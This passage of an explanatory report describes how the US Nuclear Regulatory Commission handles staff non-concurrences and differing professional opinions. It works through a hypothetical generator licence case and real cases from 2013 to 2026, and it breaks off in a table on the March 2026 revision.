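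Her form is normally due within five business days of that notice, by 17 June. She and her supervisor agree on how much working time she can spend on it. Five days is probably enough for someone who has argued the point for weeks, but it could be tight for a reviewer who discovers a problem only when the package arrives. The 2020 version omits the 2014 directive's reminder to supervisors that reviewers sometimes discover problems this late.

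In Section A of Form 757, the engineer identifies the document and gives her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and her alternative. NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019), a version of the form from just before the revision, includes guidance on describing that effect. For example, a filer might argue that the document increases the risk of a large release of radioactive material or conflicts with agency principles such as openness and reliability. The engineer writes that the plant could run for two weeks with less backup power than the safety evaluation assumes, and she asks the NRC to restore the condition.

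The employee filing the non-concurrence should refer to people by job title instead of by name, and keep the tone professional. If she accuses the project manager of misconduct, the programme manager has to forward the accusation to the inspector general and ask the employee to revise the form before screening continues. Colleagues with the same reasons can add their names, but anyone with different reasons should submit a separate form.

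The engineer also ticks a box to show whether she wants a written evaluation. If she doesn't, her supervisor and the coordinator need not write anything, although the approver must still consider her objection and sign the form. Declining the evaluation might suit someone who wants to register a view without starting a long exchange. But it would leave her with less to respond to if she later filed a DPO, because she might never learn exactly why managers disagreed.

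The programme manager checks that the filer is eligible, gives the case a tracking number and lists it on an internal website. If the programme manager rejects the form, the filer receives a written explanation and can appeal to the director of the Office of Enforcement.

Rapid resolution is attempted during this screening. The engineer meets the approver, here the division director above the licensing branch. The director offers to ask the utility whether it would request the licence condition itself, since the NRC would then not be imposing it. The engineer would accept that, but the utility declines because it wants to be able to change the arrangement later, so the case continues.

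If the utility had agreed, the engineer could have withdrawn her objection and the case would have closed. She would have been wise to get the agreement in writing first, because the non-concurrence directive has no step for documenting an informal resolution and sending it to the filer. For a differing professional opinion (DPO), the NRC's 2023 directive requires managers to document the resolution and email it to the filer, who then withdraws.

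### The supervisor, the approver and the coordinator

The engineer's chief now completes Section B. He can comment on her reasons or, if he agrees with them, record his own non-concurrence there instead of submitting another form. He must sign either way to confirm that he has read and considered the objection. According to the NRC form, Sections A and B contain personal opinions, while Section C contains the agency's official position. A critic of the amendment could later quote the engineer's text, but could not accurately present it as the NRC's view.

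The chief sends the form to the signer, the approver, the engineer and everyone on the concurrence list. Under the 2014 procedure, the engineer would have emailed Section A to the others as soon as she had a tracking number. Sending it later gives the parties a chance to settle the dispute before more people are involved. But if she withdraws during rapid resolution, the procedure has no step for telling the other reviewers about the dispute, and one of them may have needed to know.

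The document signer adds the division director, who is the approver, to the concurrence list, so the director has to agree to the amendment as well as decide how to handle the objection. The director also names a coordinator, who should work in a "neutral, facilitative manner" and know enough about the subject to organise a meaningful answer. The coordinator has to keep the engineer informed and include her in further discussions when they would help people understand the issues.

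The approver can choose to act as coordinator too, which avoids briefing another person about a minor objection. The directive doesn't limit this option to minor cases, so the same senior executive can collect the arguments about a serious objection, write the agency's answer and approve it.

Since 2020, participants have charged their time to a separate account for differing views. Previously they normally charged it to the same account as the disputed document, which made it hard to see how much time an objection took. Harrison had wanted the agency to record these hours, and the separate account should make that easier.

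### Agreeing on what the objection is

In the generator case, the coordinator, an engineer from another branch, drafts a summary of issues and sends it to the filer for correction. Suppose the coordinator writes that the filer thinks fourteen days is too long for the repair. This easy mistake would lead to an irrelevant answer, because the coordinator could just show that the calculations support fourteen days. The filer corrects the summary to state that she accepts fourteen days if the licence requires the spare generator. The coordinator enters the agreed wording in Section C, with the date.

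The review is also limited to the concerns in the summary. If the engineer notices in July that the evaluation contains an outdated figure for the plant's fuel supply, she has to raise it informally or file another non-concurrence. This limit keeps a case from growing indefinitely, but it makes the first draft of her objection more important than a reviewer with a five-day deadline may realise.

The 2014 directive suggested that the coordinator take three to five days to write the summary and the filer one or two to answer it. The 2020 version sets no time goals for these steps. It also doesn't cover what happens if the two can't agree on a summary or the filer never replies. In a DPO, by contrast, the panel can proceed on the original submission after 10 business days without a response.

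The coordinator then consults the engineer, the approver and the other reviewers before writing the evaluation, which should contain enough detail for an independent reader to understand the decision. If managers are not changing the document, the coordinator should record why. Here, the coordinator concludes that a commitment is sufficient because the risk branch estimated that the longer repair would add acceptably little risk.

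### Sending the package round again

While the coordinator is working, the approver can suspend everyone else's review of the amendment or let it continue. Either way, the completed form must go with the package to everyone on the concurrence list. Reviewers who have already agreed need not do so again unless the document changes in substance, but they can withdraw their agreement and ask for more discussion.

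This step could change the generator case. The chief of the risk branch agreed on 12 May, through his branch's own text. When he reads the form in August, he realises that his branch's estimate assumed a tested spare generator would be on site during every long repair. Because the coordinator has been using that estimate to show that the NRC does not need to guarantee the spare, the risk chief withdraws his agreement.

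His analyst repeats the calculation without the spare and finds that the risk is higher but still acceptable. The project manager corrects the safety evaluation, and the coordinator rewrites Section C. Because the substance of the document has changed, everyone who had agreed to it must agree again. The engineer still doesn't have her licence condition, but the NRC now has a much better argument for leaving it out.

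Recirculation is useful because it shows the objection to people who do not work for the approver. The risk chief and the agency's lawyer can each delay the package, and neither has the same interest in defending the licensing branch's draft. But recirculation works only if they read the form. The directive lists reading it among every employee's responsibilities, but a reviewer who finished with the package three months ago may only skim it.

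### Two signatures

Before deciding, the division director can return Section C for more work, ask for changes to the amendment or talk to the engineer. The director then signs the form, which confirms that the director considered the objection in making the decision. After that, the licensing branch chief can sign the amendment.

The engineer should see any changes to the document before the coordinator records the outcome on the form's cover page. The form has one box for a filer who agrees to the revised document, one for a filer who continues to object, and one for a filer who accepts some of the changes but still does not concur. The third fits the engineer, who welcomes the new risk calculation but still wants the condition. If the NRC promises later work in response to her objection, such as an inspection of the spare generator, the approver is responsible for getting it done and should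 tell her when it is finished or when to expect it.

When an office director or regional administrator sends a document to the EDO, or the EDO sends one to the Commission, staff must also enclose the form so the recipients can read the objection and the answer. The signer, in coordination with the approver, still decides whether the document itself mentions the disagreement.

### Delay without a veto

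The signer normally can't issue the document until the approver has signed the form. This gives the engineer some power over the timetable, though none over the decision. The directive sets no overall time limit. Participants should aim to finish within the document's normal schedule, but signers should extend it if an informed decision requires more time.

According to Nuclear News, non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, or nearly 12 weeks. If the engineer's case took that long from the day she submitted her form, the NRC would issue the amendment in September. The licensing office aimed to finish most such work within a year, and the objection would have taken up almost a quarter of that time.

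The prospect of delay gives managers a reason to take objections seriously and settle them early, but it can also distort the result. A project manager who needs the amendment out by the end of June might restore the condition to save time, whether or not the engineer was right. Colleagues might also press the engineer to withdraw her objection to avoid the delay.

If she persists and loses, however, the NRC issues the amendment over her objection, and she has to keep doing her assigned work on it. If her chief asks her to check the utility's test results for the spare generator, she can't refuse on the ground that she opposed the amendment. Without this rule, a non-concurrence would effectively become a veto whenever the objector was the only person who knew how to do the next task.

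The 2020 directive allows the agency to issue a document before answering the objection only in rare circumstances, and the signer must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, as Harrison had recommended. The licensing chief might want to sign the amendment immediately if, for example, a generator at the plant has already failed and the existing three-day limit will force the reactor to shut down tomorrow. The non-concurrence would continue after the amendment took effect. The directive appears to expect the engineer to wait until the non-concurrence ended before raising the same objection as a DPO.

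### Leaving the list of reviewers

A reviewer who disagrees does not have to file a non-concurrence. The engineer's chief, who is listed to concur for the electrical branch, might share her doubts but want to avoid a formal dispute with the licensing branch. He can ask the project manager to remove his name from the concurrence list. The official copy of the amendment will then have no box for him, rather than an empty one.

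The chief's supervisor must make sure that the remaining reviewers are still appropriate for the subject. Here, someone else would presumably have to take responsibility for the electrical part of the evaluation. The supervisor must also tell the signer and the other reviewers about the differing view before the NRC issues the document. Nobody has to complete a Form 757 or give the chief a written answer. The chief must still do any work on the package that his job requires.

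Removal is quick, and it spares a reviewer from endorsing a document or opposing it. But the signer hears the objection second-hand, possibly from someone who doesn't fully understand it, and a later reader of the amendment couldn't tell that the electrical branch's chief had declined to agree. This is a considerable loss for an agency that wants to learn from disagreements, and an employee with a serious safety concern would do better to file a non-concurrence.

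Managers can't remove an employee from the list to stop her from filing. Removal wouldn't stop the engineer anyway, because her right to object comes from having written part of the evaluation.

Under the directive, a filer who ends a formal review early must either agree to the document or ask to be removed from the concurrence list. As under the interim policy, staff then delete any sign of the objection from the concurrence page. They also send the latest version of the form to the other reviewers, who are therefore better informed than when a filer withdraws during rapid resolution.

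### Protection against reprisal

The 2020 directive keeps the ban on reprisal, which applies to colleagues as well as managers and protects coordinators and other participants as well as filers. The ban also covers discouraging someone from using the process. Managers still must not hold participants accountable for reasonable delays, though what counts as reasonable is open to argument.

The ban doesn't prevent a supervisor from taking unrelated action against a filer. Without this exception, an employee already in trouble for poor work could protect himself by objecting to something. But managers or investigators must then decide in each case whether the action really is unrelated, which is hard.

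If the engineer thinks someone has retaliated against her, she can go to:

- her supervisor or another manager
- the personnel office
- the inspector general
- the grievance procedure that applies to her job
- the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints.

The 2014 list also included the Labor Department, which enforces the Energy Reorganization Act's protections for nuclear whistleblowers. The NRC removed the department from the 2020 list, which is consistent with the doubts Pedersen had described about whether the Act covered NRC employees. But the agency's 2023 directive on DPOs still mentions a complaint under the Act as a possible remedy.

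The two directives also differ on performance ratings. In 2014 the NRC required managers to ensure that appraisals did not "reflect negatively" on participation in a non-concurrence, and the 2023 DPO directive has a similar requirement. The 2020 non-concurrence directive bans retaliatory personnel actions in general but does not mention appraisals in that passage. A retaliatory rating would probably still break the rule, but it was strange to drop the explicit reference, because lower ratings were the specific complaint that filers had made to the auditors in 2010.

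By 2023 the agency had a separate policy on allegations of retaliation against people who raise safety concerns. The DPO directive lists this policy among the options for employees. The policy's title suggests that it would also help the engineer, but she would not learn about it from the 2020 directive.

Under the 2020 directive, the Office of Enforcement and the personnel office should also collect figures on alleged reprisals against filers, without details of individual cases. The NRC had given them the same task in 2014, but Pedersen could find no central record of complaints when she looked several years later. Repeating the instruction therefore gives little assurance that anyone is collecting the figures.

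### A reviewer from the same chain of command

The most serious criticism of the process is that the approver belongs to the management line that produced the document. In the generator case, the division director supervises the licensing chief who will sign the amendment, and has to explain to the office director why the amendment is late. The director may also have approved the practice of using commitments in place of licence conditions. An approver one level up is less attached to the draft's wording but may have just as much interest in issuing it.

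The approver may also have authority over the filer. The 2020 directive disqualifies a senior executive who is the filer's immediate supervisor, but not one who is that supervisor's boss. If the electrical and licensing branches belonged to the same division, the engineer would be asking her own division director to overrule a colleague of her chief. Under the DPO rules, that director could not chair her panel.

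It makes sense to keep the decision with line managers because the division director can order a change to the amendment the same day and will be responsible for the consequences. Many objections also concern matters such as wording or consistency, for which an independent review would be excessive.

An unsuccessful filer may start again with a DPO, which does provide an independent panel. This only partly defends the process, because the panel's advice comes so late. If the non-concurrence took 59 business days and the agency met its 2023 goal of 135 for the DPO, the engineer would wait about nine months from her first filing for a decision that considered a panel's advice. With an appeal, the total would exceed a year. Meanwhile, the utility could carry out several two-week repairs under the terms she considers unsafe. The wait would be much shorter if the agency met its 2026 targets.

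The head of the office that issued the document normally decides the DPO, so the second decision may not be very independent of the first, either. When a division director signs a document, the 2020 directive may make the head of the office the approver. The same official could then reject a non-concurrence and, a few months later, decide the DPO about it. Under the 2014 directive, the division director would normally have been the approver, so the head of the office could have decided the DPO without having already ruled on the non-concurrence. The head of the office can delegate the DPO to a deputy, but the DPO directive does not require this.

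A similar problem arises with documents that the EDO signs. The lead office director normally acts as approver and would normally also decide a DPO. The appeal would then go to the EDO, who signed the document.

John Ma's DPO led to an inspection and a recommendation for further checks, but only after the NRC had certified the design. This second route can correct a mistake or strengthen the grounds for a decision, but it can't give the NRC independent advice before the agency acts.

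An approver can probably still get such advice. The 2014 directive expressly allowed approvers to consult other offices, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards or experts outside the agency. The 2020 version omits that passage, although it refers to cases in which someone seeks "outside input". It also lets a filer discuss an open case in detail at the advisory committee's meetings, including public ones, if she coordinates with her managers and follows the rules on sensitive information. Under the 2014 directive, employees could tell people outside the agency only that a case existed and its general nature. For a dispute as technical as Ma's, the committee could provide an independent opinion while the document was still a draft, but the filer has no right to demand one.

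### The two processes compared

The table compares the NRC's 2020 non-concurrence directive with its 2023 DPO directive. The time goals are those that applied before March 2026.

| | Non-concurrence | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| When an employee can file | While the document is in formal concurrence | After a signed and dated record has established the agency's position |
| Who can file | Employees who write, contribute to or review the document, and others with management's permission | Almost all employees, and contractors |
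| Anonymity | None; the filer signs the form, which goes to the document's other reviewers | No anonymous filing, but a manager or the programme manager can submit the DPO and try to keep the filer's name confidential |
| Who reviews the objection | A coordinator, or the approver acting as one | An independent panel, normally of three people |
| Who decides | The approver, normally the senior executive above the document signer | The head of the office or region that issued the document, or a deputy |
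| Time goal | Five business days to submit the form; none for the whole process | 135 business days, and another 77 for an appeal |
| Appeal | None, but the filer can raise the same objection as a DPO | Employees can appeal to the EDO or the Commission; contractors cannot appeal |
| Record | Form 757, which the NRC keeps for as long as the disputed document | A case file with the submission, panel report and decision, which the NRC keeps for 30 years |

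## What goes on record and what the public sees

Suppose the NRC has issued the amendment in the generator case and the engineer still objects. Her Form 757 is now an official record, but whether people outside the agency ever get to read it depends partly on what she asked for and partly on her managers.

### Where the form goes

Under the NRC's 2020 directive, staff must keep every non-concurrence form, even if the filer didn't want a written answer or ended the case early. They normally file each form in ADAMS once the case is complete, in the same package as the disputed document, so NRC staff who look up the document years later should also find the objection. Forms containing allegations or certain security information go into other record systems.

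The programme manager also posts closed cases, including non-public ones, on an internal website. Most NRC employees can open a non-public form, although managers can restrict access if it contains sensitive information, such as a company's proprietary data. An engineer who fears her colleagues' reaction therefore gains little by keeping her form non-public, because they can still read it and see her name on it.

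### Who decides whether to publish it

The filer indicates on the form whether she wants management to consider releasing it to the public. If she says no, the agency normally won't release it voluntarily. If she says yes, the coordinator checks at the end of the case that she still wants this, then organises a review of what the agency can release. Management can publish the whole form, black out parts of it or refuse to release it.

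The 2020 directive does not specify which manager decides whether to release a form to the public. The NRC's 2019 version of the form assigned that decision to the approver. If that is still the practice, the division director who rejected the engineer's argument would also decide whether outsiders could read it. The agency's lawyers must agree to the release of any form that contains legal advice or involves NRC attorneys. The directive sets no deadline for the decision and gives the filer no appeal against a refusal.

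A filer can also give up the chance of publication without meaning to. If she ticks the box saying she doesn't need a written evaluation, perhaps to save everyone time, staff must file the form as non-public. This is understandable, since the public would otherwise see her criticism without an answer from the agency.

Anyone can request a non-public form under the Freedom of Information Act, even if the filer wanted it kept internal. The agency might still withhold some of the text, because the Act exempts some material, including certain internal advice given before a decision. The requester also has to know or guess that the form exists. A request for all the forms from a particular year would avoid this problem, though it would probably take longer than a request for one.

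### When staff must tell a wider audience

Staff must show some objections to people who weren't involved in the review. When they send a disputed paper to the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) or the Commission, they must enclose the non-concurrence form, even if the form isn't public.

If the filer discontinued the case, however, the EDO decides whether to mention it to the Commission and whether to enclose the form. Unlike under the interim policy, Commissioners may therefore not hear about an argument that an employee dropped, even if she dropped it because she was tired of the dispute.

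A different rule covers proposed regulations and other documents on which the NRC seeks public comment. The agency announces these in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. If there is a public non-concurrence form, the agency must mention the objection in the notice and give the form's ADAMS number so that people can read it before they comment. It must do the same in the notice for the final document. The approver can add a short account of the dispute.

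If the non-concurrence form is non-public, staff consult the director of the Office of Enforcement about whether to discuss the technical details publicly. A notice that doesn't mention an objection is therefore poor evidence that nobody objected. People commenting on a proposed rule may have to find a problem on their own that an NRC engineer has already described in a non-public form.

The third audience is a licensing board, a panel of judges that hears challenges to NRC licensing decisions. Suppose a residents' group has won a hearing on the generator amendment and argues that the utility's promise to bring in a spare generator isn't enough. The engineer's form makes the same argument, so it is clearly relevant. The approver consults the agency's lawyers and decides whether to notify the board. The approver knows the case well but has just approved the agency's answer to the objection,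 and telling the board about the objection could help the residents.

### Endings that leave no mark on the document

If the engineer continues to object, the amendment's concurrence page should show her non-concurrence, just as it shows other people's agreement. Several other outcomes leave no sign of the dispute on that page.

| How the disagreement ends | What the concurrence page shows | What happens to Form 757 |
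|---|---|---|
| The filer still objects | A non-concurrence | Staff keep it, and management may publish it if the filer asks |
| The filer comes to agree | Ordinary agreement | Staff keep it, and management may publish it if the filer asks |
| The filer discontinues the case | Ordinary agreement, or no entry for the filer | Staff keep it for internal use only |
| A reviewer asks to leave the concurrence list | No entry for the reviewer | There is no form |

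Someone who reads only the amendment can't tell whether a reviewer filed a non-concurrence and was later persuaded, or never had any doubts. If the reviewer did file, the form may be public, but the reader would have to know to look for it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* says that if a reviewer had disagreed and remained dissatisfied, the review block would have shown that person's name with a non-concurrence. This reasonably describes how the block should look after a formal objection. Under the 2020 rules, however, a dissatisfied reviewer can also leave the list, which makes the block look unanimous.

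The form's cover page has another box for cases that ended because managers withdrew the disputed document. A withdrawal might be a complete success for the filer if her objection was the reason for it. But outside readers would have no issued document to lead them to the case.

### Judging the process from public forms

These rules make public forms an unreliable sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff file 40 non-concurrences. In 10, managers make the change the filer wanted, and the filer discontinues the case. In another 10, the filer comes to agree after changes to the document and lets the process finish. In the last 20, the filer gets nothing and still objects.

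None of the first ten forms would be published. Filers in the second group may not care much about publication, so suppose two of their forms are published, along with ten from the last group. The public would then see 12 forms, two of which led to a change, and might conclude that objections succeed one time in six, when the real figure would be one in two.

Public forms could also make the process look fairer than it is. The record of a filer who dropped her case because her supervisor pressured her would sit in the same internal files as that of a filer who got everything she wanted. Filers who fear attention may ask for their forms to stay non-public, and managers may be less willing to publish forms that embarrass them. Readers can use the public forms to judge whether a particular argument got a good answer, but not to work out how often objections succeed or how often filers suffer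 for raising them.

Tracking numbers allow a partial check on how much is missing from the public record. If the programme manager numbers cases in order each year, a form labelled NCP-2013-015 means there were at least 15 cases in 2013. If a search found only four public forms from that year, at least 11 others would be missing. The numbers can't be used to count reviewers who left a concurrence list, or disputes that ended before anyone filed a form.

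NRC employees can see much more of the process because they can also read most of the non-public forms. An employee assessing the process could compare discontinued cases with completed ones, but would still miss the removals.

### Two forms from 2013

Two cases from 2013 show how much public records can differ. Both began under the interim policy, so they don't show how managers have applied the 2020 rules.

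According to a note on the cover page of the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010*, the agency redacted the record before a "discretionary release", meaning one that it chose to make. The note is a standard sentence, and the instruction telling staff to include one of several such statements is still above it. The note doesn't include the kind of information the agency removed or the reason for removing it.

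This cover page shows that an employee filed an objection in 2013 and that managers were willing to publish at least part of the record. It identifies the disputed document only by its ADAMS number, ML13184A232, and doesn't give the document's title, the filer's job or the outcome. A reader who couldn't find the document wouldn't know whether the dispute was about a reactor or an office procedure.

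The other case, NCP-2013-015, concerned an assessment of the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a gas-cooled reactor that the Department of Energy was planning. Three project managers, Donald Carlson, James Shea and Arlon Costa, had agreed to the assessment and then changed their minds. They wanted to add three paragraphs explaining that some NRC guidance for ordinary water-cooled reactors had little relevance to this design. In the form the NRC made public, their supervisor answered that the document was "already clear enough" and that the change wasn't worth a delay.

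Managers then delayed the document to make major revisions for other reasons. This removed the main argument against adding the paragraphs, so they agreed to add the first two as proposed and the third with some changes. The form includes a frank explanation of the decision. The managers still did not think the paragraphs were necessary, but adding them would no longer cause a delay.

Costa then concurred, while Carlson and Shea continued to object. Someone who looked only at the ticked boxes on the cover page could easily miss that the agency had accepted nearly everything the filers proposed. NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant* (2014), the public list of the documents in the package, helps to explain why Carlson and Shea held out. It includes a second non-concurrence, *Non-Concurrence Process* (Carlson and Shea, 2014), which opposed the major revisions. They asked for that form to be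 public too.

The package also shows how the filing system should work. On 21 July 2014, the agency released both objections together with the letter to the Department of Energy and its enclosures, so a reader who found the letter would also find the dispute.

### The reactor oversight paper

A more recent record describes the dispute but does not include the objection itself. In NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (6 February 2026), the EDO asked the Commission to approve large changes to how the agency inspects operating reactors. Together with changes already made, they would cut direct inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. But the non-concurrence concerned a different part of the paper, which covers what problems inspectors should write up.

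NRC inspectors grade their findings by colour, and Green is the lowest grade, for problems of very low safety significance. Below Green are "minor" problems, which inspectors generally leave out of their public reports. The staff wanted to raise the threshold for Green to problems that had an actual impact, such as a reactor shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job.

For example, an inspector might discover that a calculation error has left an emergency generator with 2 percent spare capacity instead of 10 percent. Under the proposal this would be minor, because the plant has lost some safety margin but the generator can still power everything it needs to. The utility would still have to correct the error, but people who rely on inspection reports probably wouldn't hear about it.

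The staff argued that the old test was too subjective and that inspectors could treat similar problems differently. The number of Green findings had varied considerably between the NRC's regions, and the gap peaked in 2013. The staff acknowledged that publishing fewer findings could reduce outsiders' confidence in the inspections.

The paper's summary mentions that the staff considered "an alternative view expressed through a non-concurrence" about this screening. The non-concurrence form (NCP-2025-006) and the agency's answer are in a non-public enclosure sent to the Commissioners. According to a stamp on the first page, the agency would release everything else within ten working days. The paper gives no reason for withholding the enclosure. The filer may have asked for the form to stay non-public, or management may have decided against releasing it.

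On the concurrence page at the end, the entry for Region III is marked "(non-concur)" and dated 7 October 2025. The other three regions had agreed by the day before. The person who signed for Region III probably filed the form, though the page does not establish this. Anyone signing a Commission paper for a whole region is likely to be a senior manager, so this was probably not a dispute between a junior engineer and a branch chief.

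The ADAMS numbers appear to encode the year and day when staff created each record. If so, the paper and its first two enclosures date from 4 September. The third enclosure, an evaluation of the new screening criteria, dates from 9 October, two days after the Region III entry. The staff may have added this enclosure in response to the objection, but they could equally have planned it all along.

The public version doesn't reveal the filer's reasons, who decided the case or whether the proposal changed as a result. The paper lists an effect on public confidence as a disadvantage, and the filer may have objected to that or to something else, such as losing early warning of equipment problems. The brief mention does give anyone who wants the reasons a tracking number to cite in a Freedom of Information Act request.

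According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), revised screening guidance that took effect on 18 May 2026 makes clear that inspectors will not report every performance deficiency as a finding. The agency therefore still moved in the direction the staff had proposed, although the objection may have affected how far it went.

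## The BWRX-300 letter of 2025 and the faster process of 2026

The NRC withheld the objection to its inspection paper but released a redacted copy of another from 2025, NCP-2025-003. In it, two senior engineers and a branch chief, Santosh Bhatt, Ryan Nolan and Rebecca Patton, opposed a letter telling the reactor designer GE-Hitachi how the agency interprets one of its own definitions. The case took 60 business days, almost exactly the historical average. In March 2026 the NRC set a target of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences, so the dates in this case give a rough idea of how the new deadlines could affect a difficult one.

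### What GE-Hitachi asked

GE-Hitachi designed the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor. On 10 September 2024 the company asked the NRC for a "legal interpretation" to support the agency's review of a topical report on the reactor's safety strategy. (The NRC can review a topical report once, and later applications can refer to the result.) The request concerned the term "safety-related", which identifies the equipment that must meet the strictest requirements.

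Under NRC regulations, equipment is safety-related if a plant relies on it to do any of these things during and after the events that the plant must be designed for:

- keep intact the pipes and vessels that hold the reactor's cooling water
- shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe shutdown condition
- prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the plant to doses comparable to the regulatory limits.

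The NRC also has a broader category, "important to safety", for equipment that a plant must have to meet the agency's general design criteria. This equipment needs a quality assurance programme too, but not the special treatment that safety-related equipment gets.

The NRC blacked out GE-Hitachi's exact question, but its eventual letter, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Response to Inquiry* (2025), still shows a discussion of fuel design limits. A designer proposes these limits to protect the fuel, and the reactor must stay within them during normal operation and the minor upsets expected in the plant's lifetime. The definition of "safety-related" does not mention these limits, so GE-Hitachi was probably asking whether equipment that keeps the fuel within them during an upset has to be safety-related.

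Suppose a pump stops and the fuel starts to heat up. A control system reacts fast enough to keep the fuel within its limits. Without that system, a few fuel rods might be damaged, but the reactor would still shut down and cool, and almost no radioactive material would escape. If a "safe shutdown" includes staying within the fuel limits, the control system is safety-related. The NRC once defined "safe shutdown", for a different purpose, as a state in which the nuclear reaction has stopped, heat is being removed and radioactive material is contained. Under that definition, the control system might only be "important to safety", and the company could build it to less demanding standards.

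### The objection

Managers in the Division of New and Renewed Licenses told technical staff what position the reply should take. Bhatt and Patton filed their non-concurrences on 10 March 2025, and Nolan followed on 14 March. A fourth engineer, John Lehning, helped write the objection but was not on the concurrence list.

The filers argued mainly that the NRC had settled the meaning of the disputed term over about 50 years of licensing reviews. They cited a 1975 letter to General Electric, a generic safety issue from 1978, the agency's reassessment of older plants and its fire protection rule. In their view, managers had considered only the definition's wording and ignored its purpose, its context and how the agency had applied it.

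GE-Hitachi had listed reactors for which it said the NRC had already accepted its approach. The filers checked those approvals and others and found no compelling precedent. They added that staff had consistently told the company otherwise before it applied. To support their reading, they also cited a recent decision that NRC management had made in response to an earlier differing view.

If the regulation's meaning was settled, the letter would change it, and the filers argued that staff had no authority to change a regulation by writing to one company. The agency would have to propose a new rule, announce it in the Federal Register and consider public comments. The filers also cited NRC guidance that relaxing a requirement should typically reduce safety very little or not at all, and they had no reason to believe that managers had checked this. They warned that the new reading could spread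 to all operating reactors, and that managers did not appear to have documented the consequences if it did.

The filers proposed other ways for GE-Hitachi to get what it wanted, including asking for an exemption or developing a different measure of whether the equipment performed well enough. An exemption would make the company justify its own design while leaving the rule unchanged for everyone else. This was a reasonable compromise, though it would mean more work for GE-Hitachi, and that work would be unnecessary if the regulation already allowed the company's approach.

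In Section B, one supervisor supported the employee's right to take part but had no responsibility for the letter, and another wrote only that he had read and understood the objection. Patton, who headed Nolan's branch, also filled in a Section B and noted that she agreed with the objection she had signed.

Technical staff disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The concurrence table shows that a technical specialist in Bhatt's branch agreed to the letter on 10 March, and one in Nolan and Patton's branch agreed on 3 April.

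### Management's answer

Greg Bowman, the approver, rejected the objection on 14 July, concluding that the letter needed no change. He had an assessment from a technical expert in the NRC's research office, and the agency's lawyers had reviewed the letter.

The NRC blacked out most of Bowman's reasoning about what the definition means. Bowman decided that the precedents did not need a detailed review, because companies can have good reasons to do more than the regulations require. For example, a stricter standard might make an application easier to approve. In Bowman's view, the decision did not relax a requirement but only gave GE-Hitachi flexibility that the regulations already contained. The NRC would judge future applications from other companies on their own merits.

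Most of this follows if Bowman was right about the definition, since the NRC doesn't need a new rule to let a company do what the old rule allows. The point about precedents is less convincing, because it explains why companies might have followed a stricter standard but not why the NRC might have told them to, as the filers suggested it had in 1975. Bowman may have dealt with this in the redacted passages. The answer about the rest of the industry is the weakest, because a promise to consider each application separately leaves unclear how many plants could use the new reading or what they might change.

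Bowman had also made the earlier decision that the filers cited, and replied that it depended on the circumstances of that review and did not set a precedent. Bowman was well placed to explain the earlier decision but also had to judge whether it conflicted with Bowman's later one, and the filers had no independent panel to ask.

The filers continued to non-concur, and the NRC issued the letter on 31 July. They may still have influenced it, since they met managers several times during the review and suggested changes. The draft's title called it a response to a "request for legal interpretation", but the final letter is a response to an "inquiry". The NRC also told GE-Hitachi that it had not relied on the company's precedents, that it was not endorsing them, and that the letter was not a finding that the reactor was safe. These caveats address some of the filers' concerns, but the public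 documents don't show whether the objection led to them.

### What the redactions hide

The NRC's redactions are inside double square brackets, which the agency normally uses for a company's proprietary information. They cover GE-Hitachi's question, the agency's direct answer, the names of the plants in the dispute over precedents, and most of the filers' quotations from older documents. The NRC even redacted what the filers wrote about the contents of its published fire protection rule, presumably because that text would have revealed the question.

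A reader can therefore follow the structure of the argument but can't judge its central point. The filers claimed five decades of consistent practice, but Bowman had also reviewed the regulatory history and reached the opposite conclusion. The passages that would show who had the better evidence are missing from both sides' arguments.

This gives some support to the filers' complaint about procedure. In a rulemaking, the NRC would have had to publish and explain the proposed meaning. Because it answered one company's inquiry instead, other reactor owners and the public know that the agency took a position on an important definition, but not exactly what that position was.

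### Where the new deadlines came from

Four days before Bowman's decision, the NRC told Congress in its report *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025) that it intended to resolve such cases much faster. The report's cover letter was dated 10 July.

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the use of new nuclear technology, required the report. Among other things, Congress told the NRC to assess updating its "Differing Professional Views or Opinions process" so that an objection would affect decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. The Act used a name for the process that had been out of date since 2004, and it set no deadline for resolving objections. It did not mention non-concurrences, but the NRC chose to apply the principle to them as well.

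Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump on 23 May 2025, added more general pressure. Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The agency has been rewriting internal guidance as part of a wider attempt to change its culture. The order also called for fixed licensing deadlines. On an 18-month schedule, a non-concurrence that stopped all other work for 59 business days would take about a sixth of the time.

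The idea of proportionate effort predated both documents. Harrison had recommended it in 2018, and in its 2014 directive the NRC had already told staff to consider an issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, as well as the reviewers' other work. In 2025 the agency added a formal rating and a short time limit.

Under the July 2025 plan, staff would rate each issue with an analysis tool.

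| Rating | What happens to the issue |
|---|---|
| Low | Staff document it and close it with no further action |
| Medium | Staff look for gaps in regulations or guidance and for possible violations, then advise the decision-maker |
| High | The agency moves it to another process, such as the one for urgent safety issues at reactors |

The NRC planned to finish non-concurrences within 20 days and DPOs within 30, but employees would first have to use the Open Door Policy, which had been optional.

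The plan also abolished DPO appeals. Employees had submitted 63 DPOs since 2008 and appealed 25 of them, but only one appeal had changed the outcome. An appeal could add up to 92 business days, including the time to prepare it, so the agency concluded that appeals weren't worth the effort.

One success in 25 is a low rate, but it doesn't capture everything appeals achieve. John Ma's appeal would presumably count among the other 24, yet it led to recommendations for further checks. The possibility of an appeal can also matter to officials who never face one, because they know that someone more senior might read their reasoning. Without appeals, the office that issued a document would normally make the final decision on a DPO about it. Employees could still take a safety concern to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, a right that the NRC's 2023 directive treats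 as separate from the DPO process.

### The revision of March 2026

The NRC introduced the revised Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026, with even shorter targets than it had planned the previous summer.

| | Before the changes | July 2025 plan | March 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|
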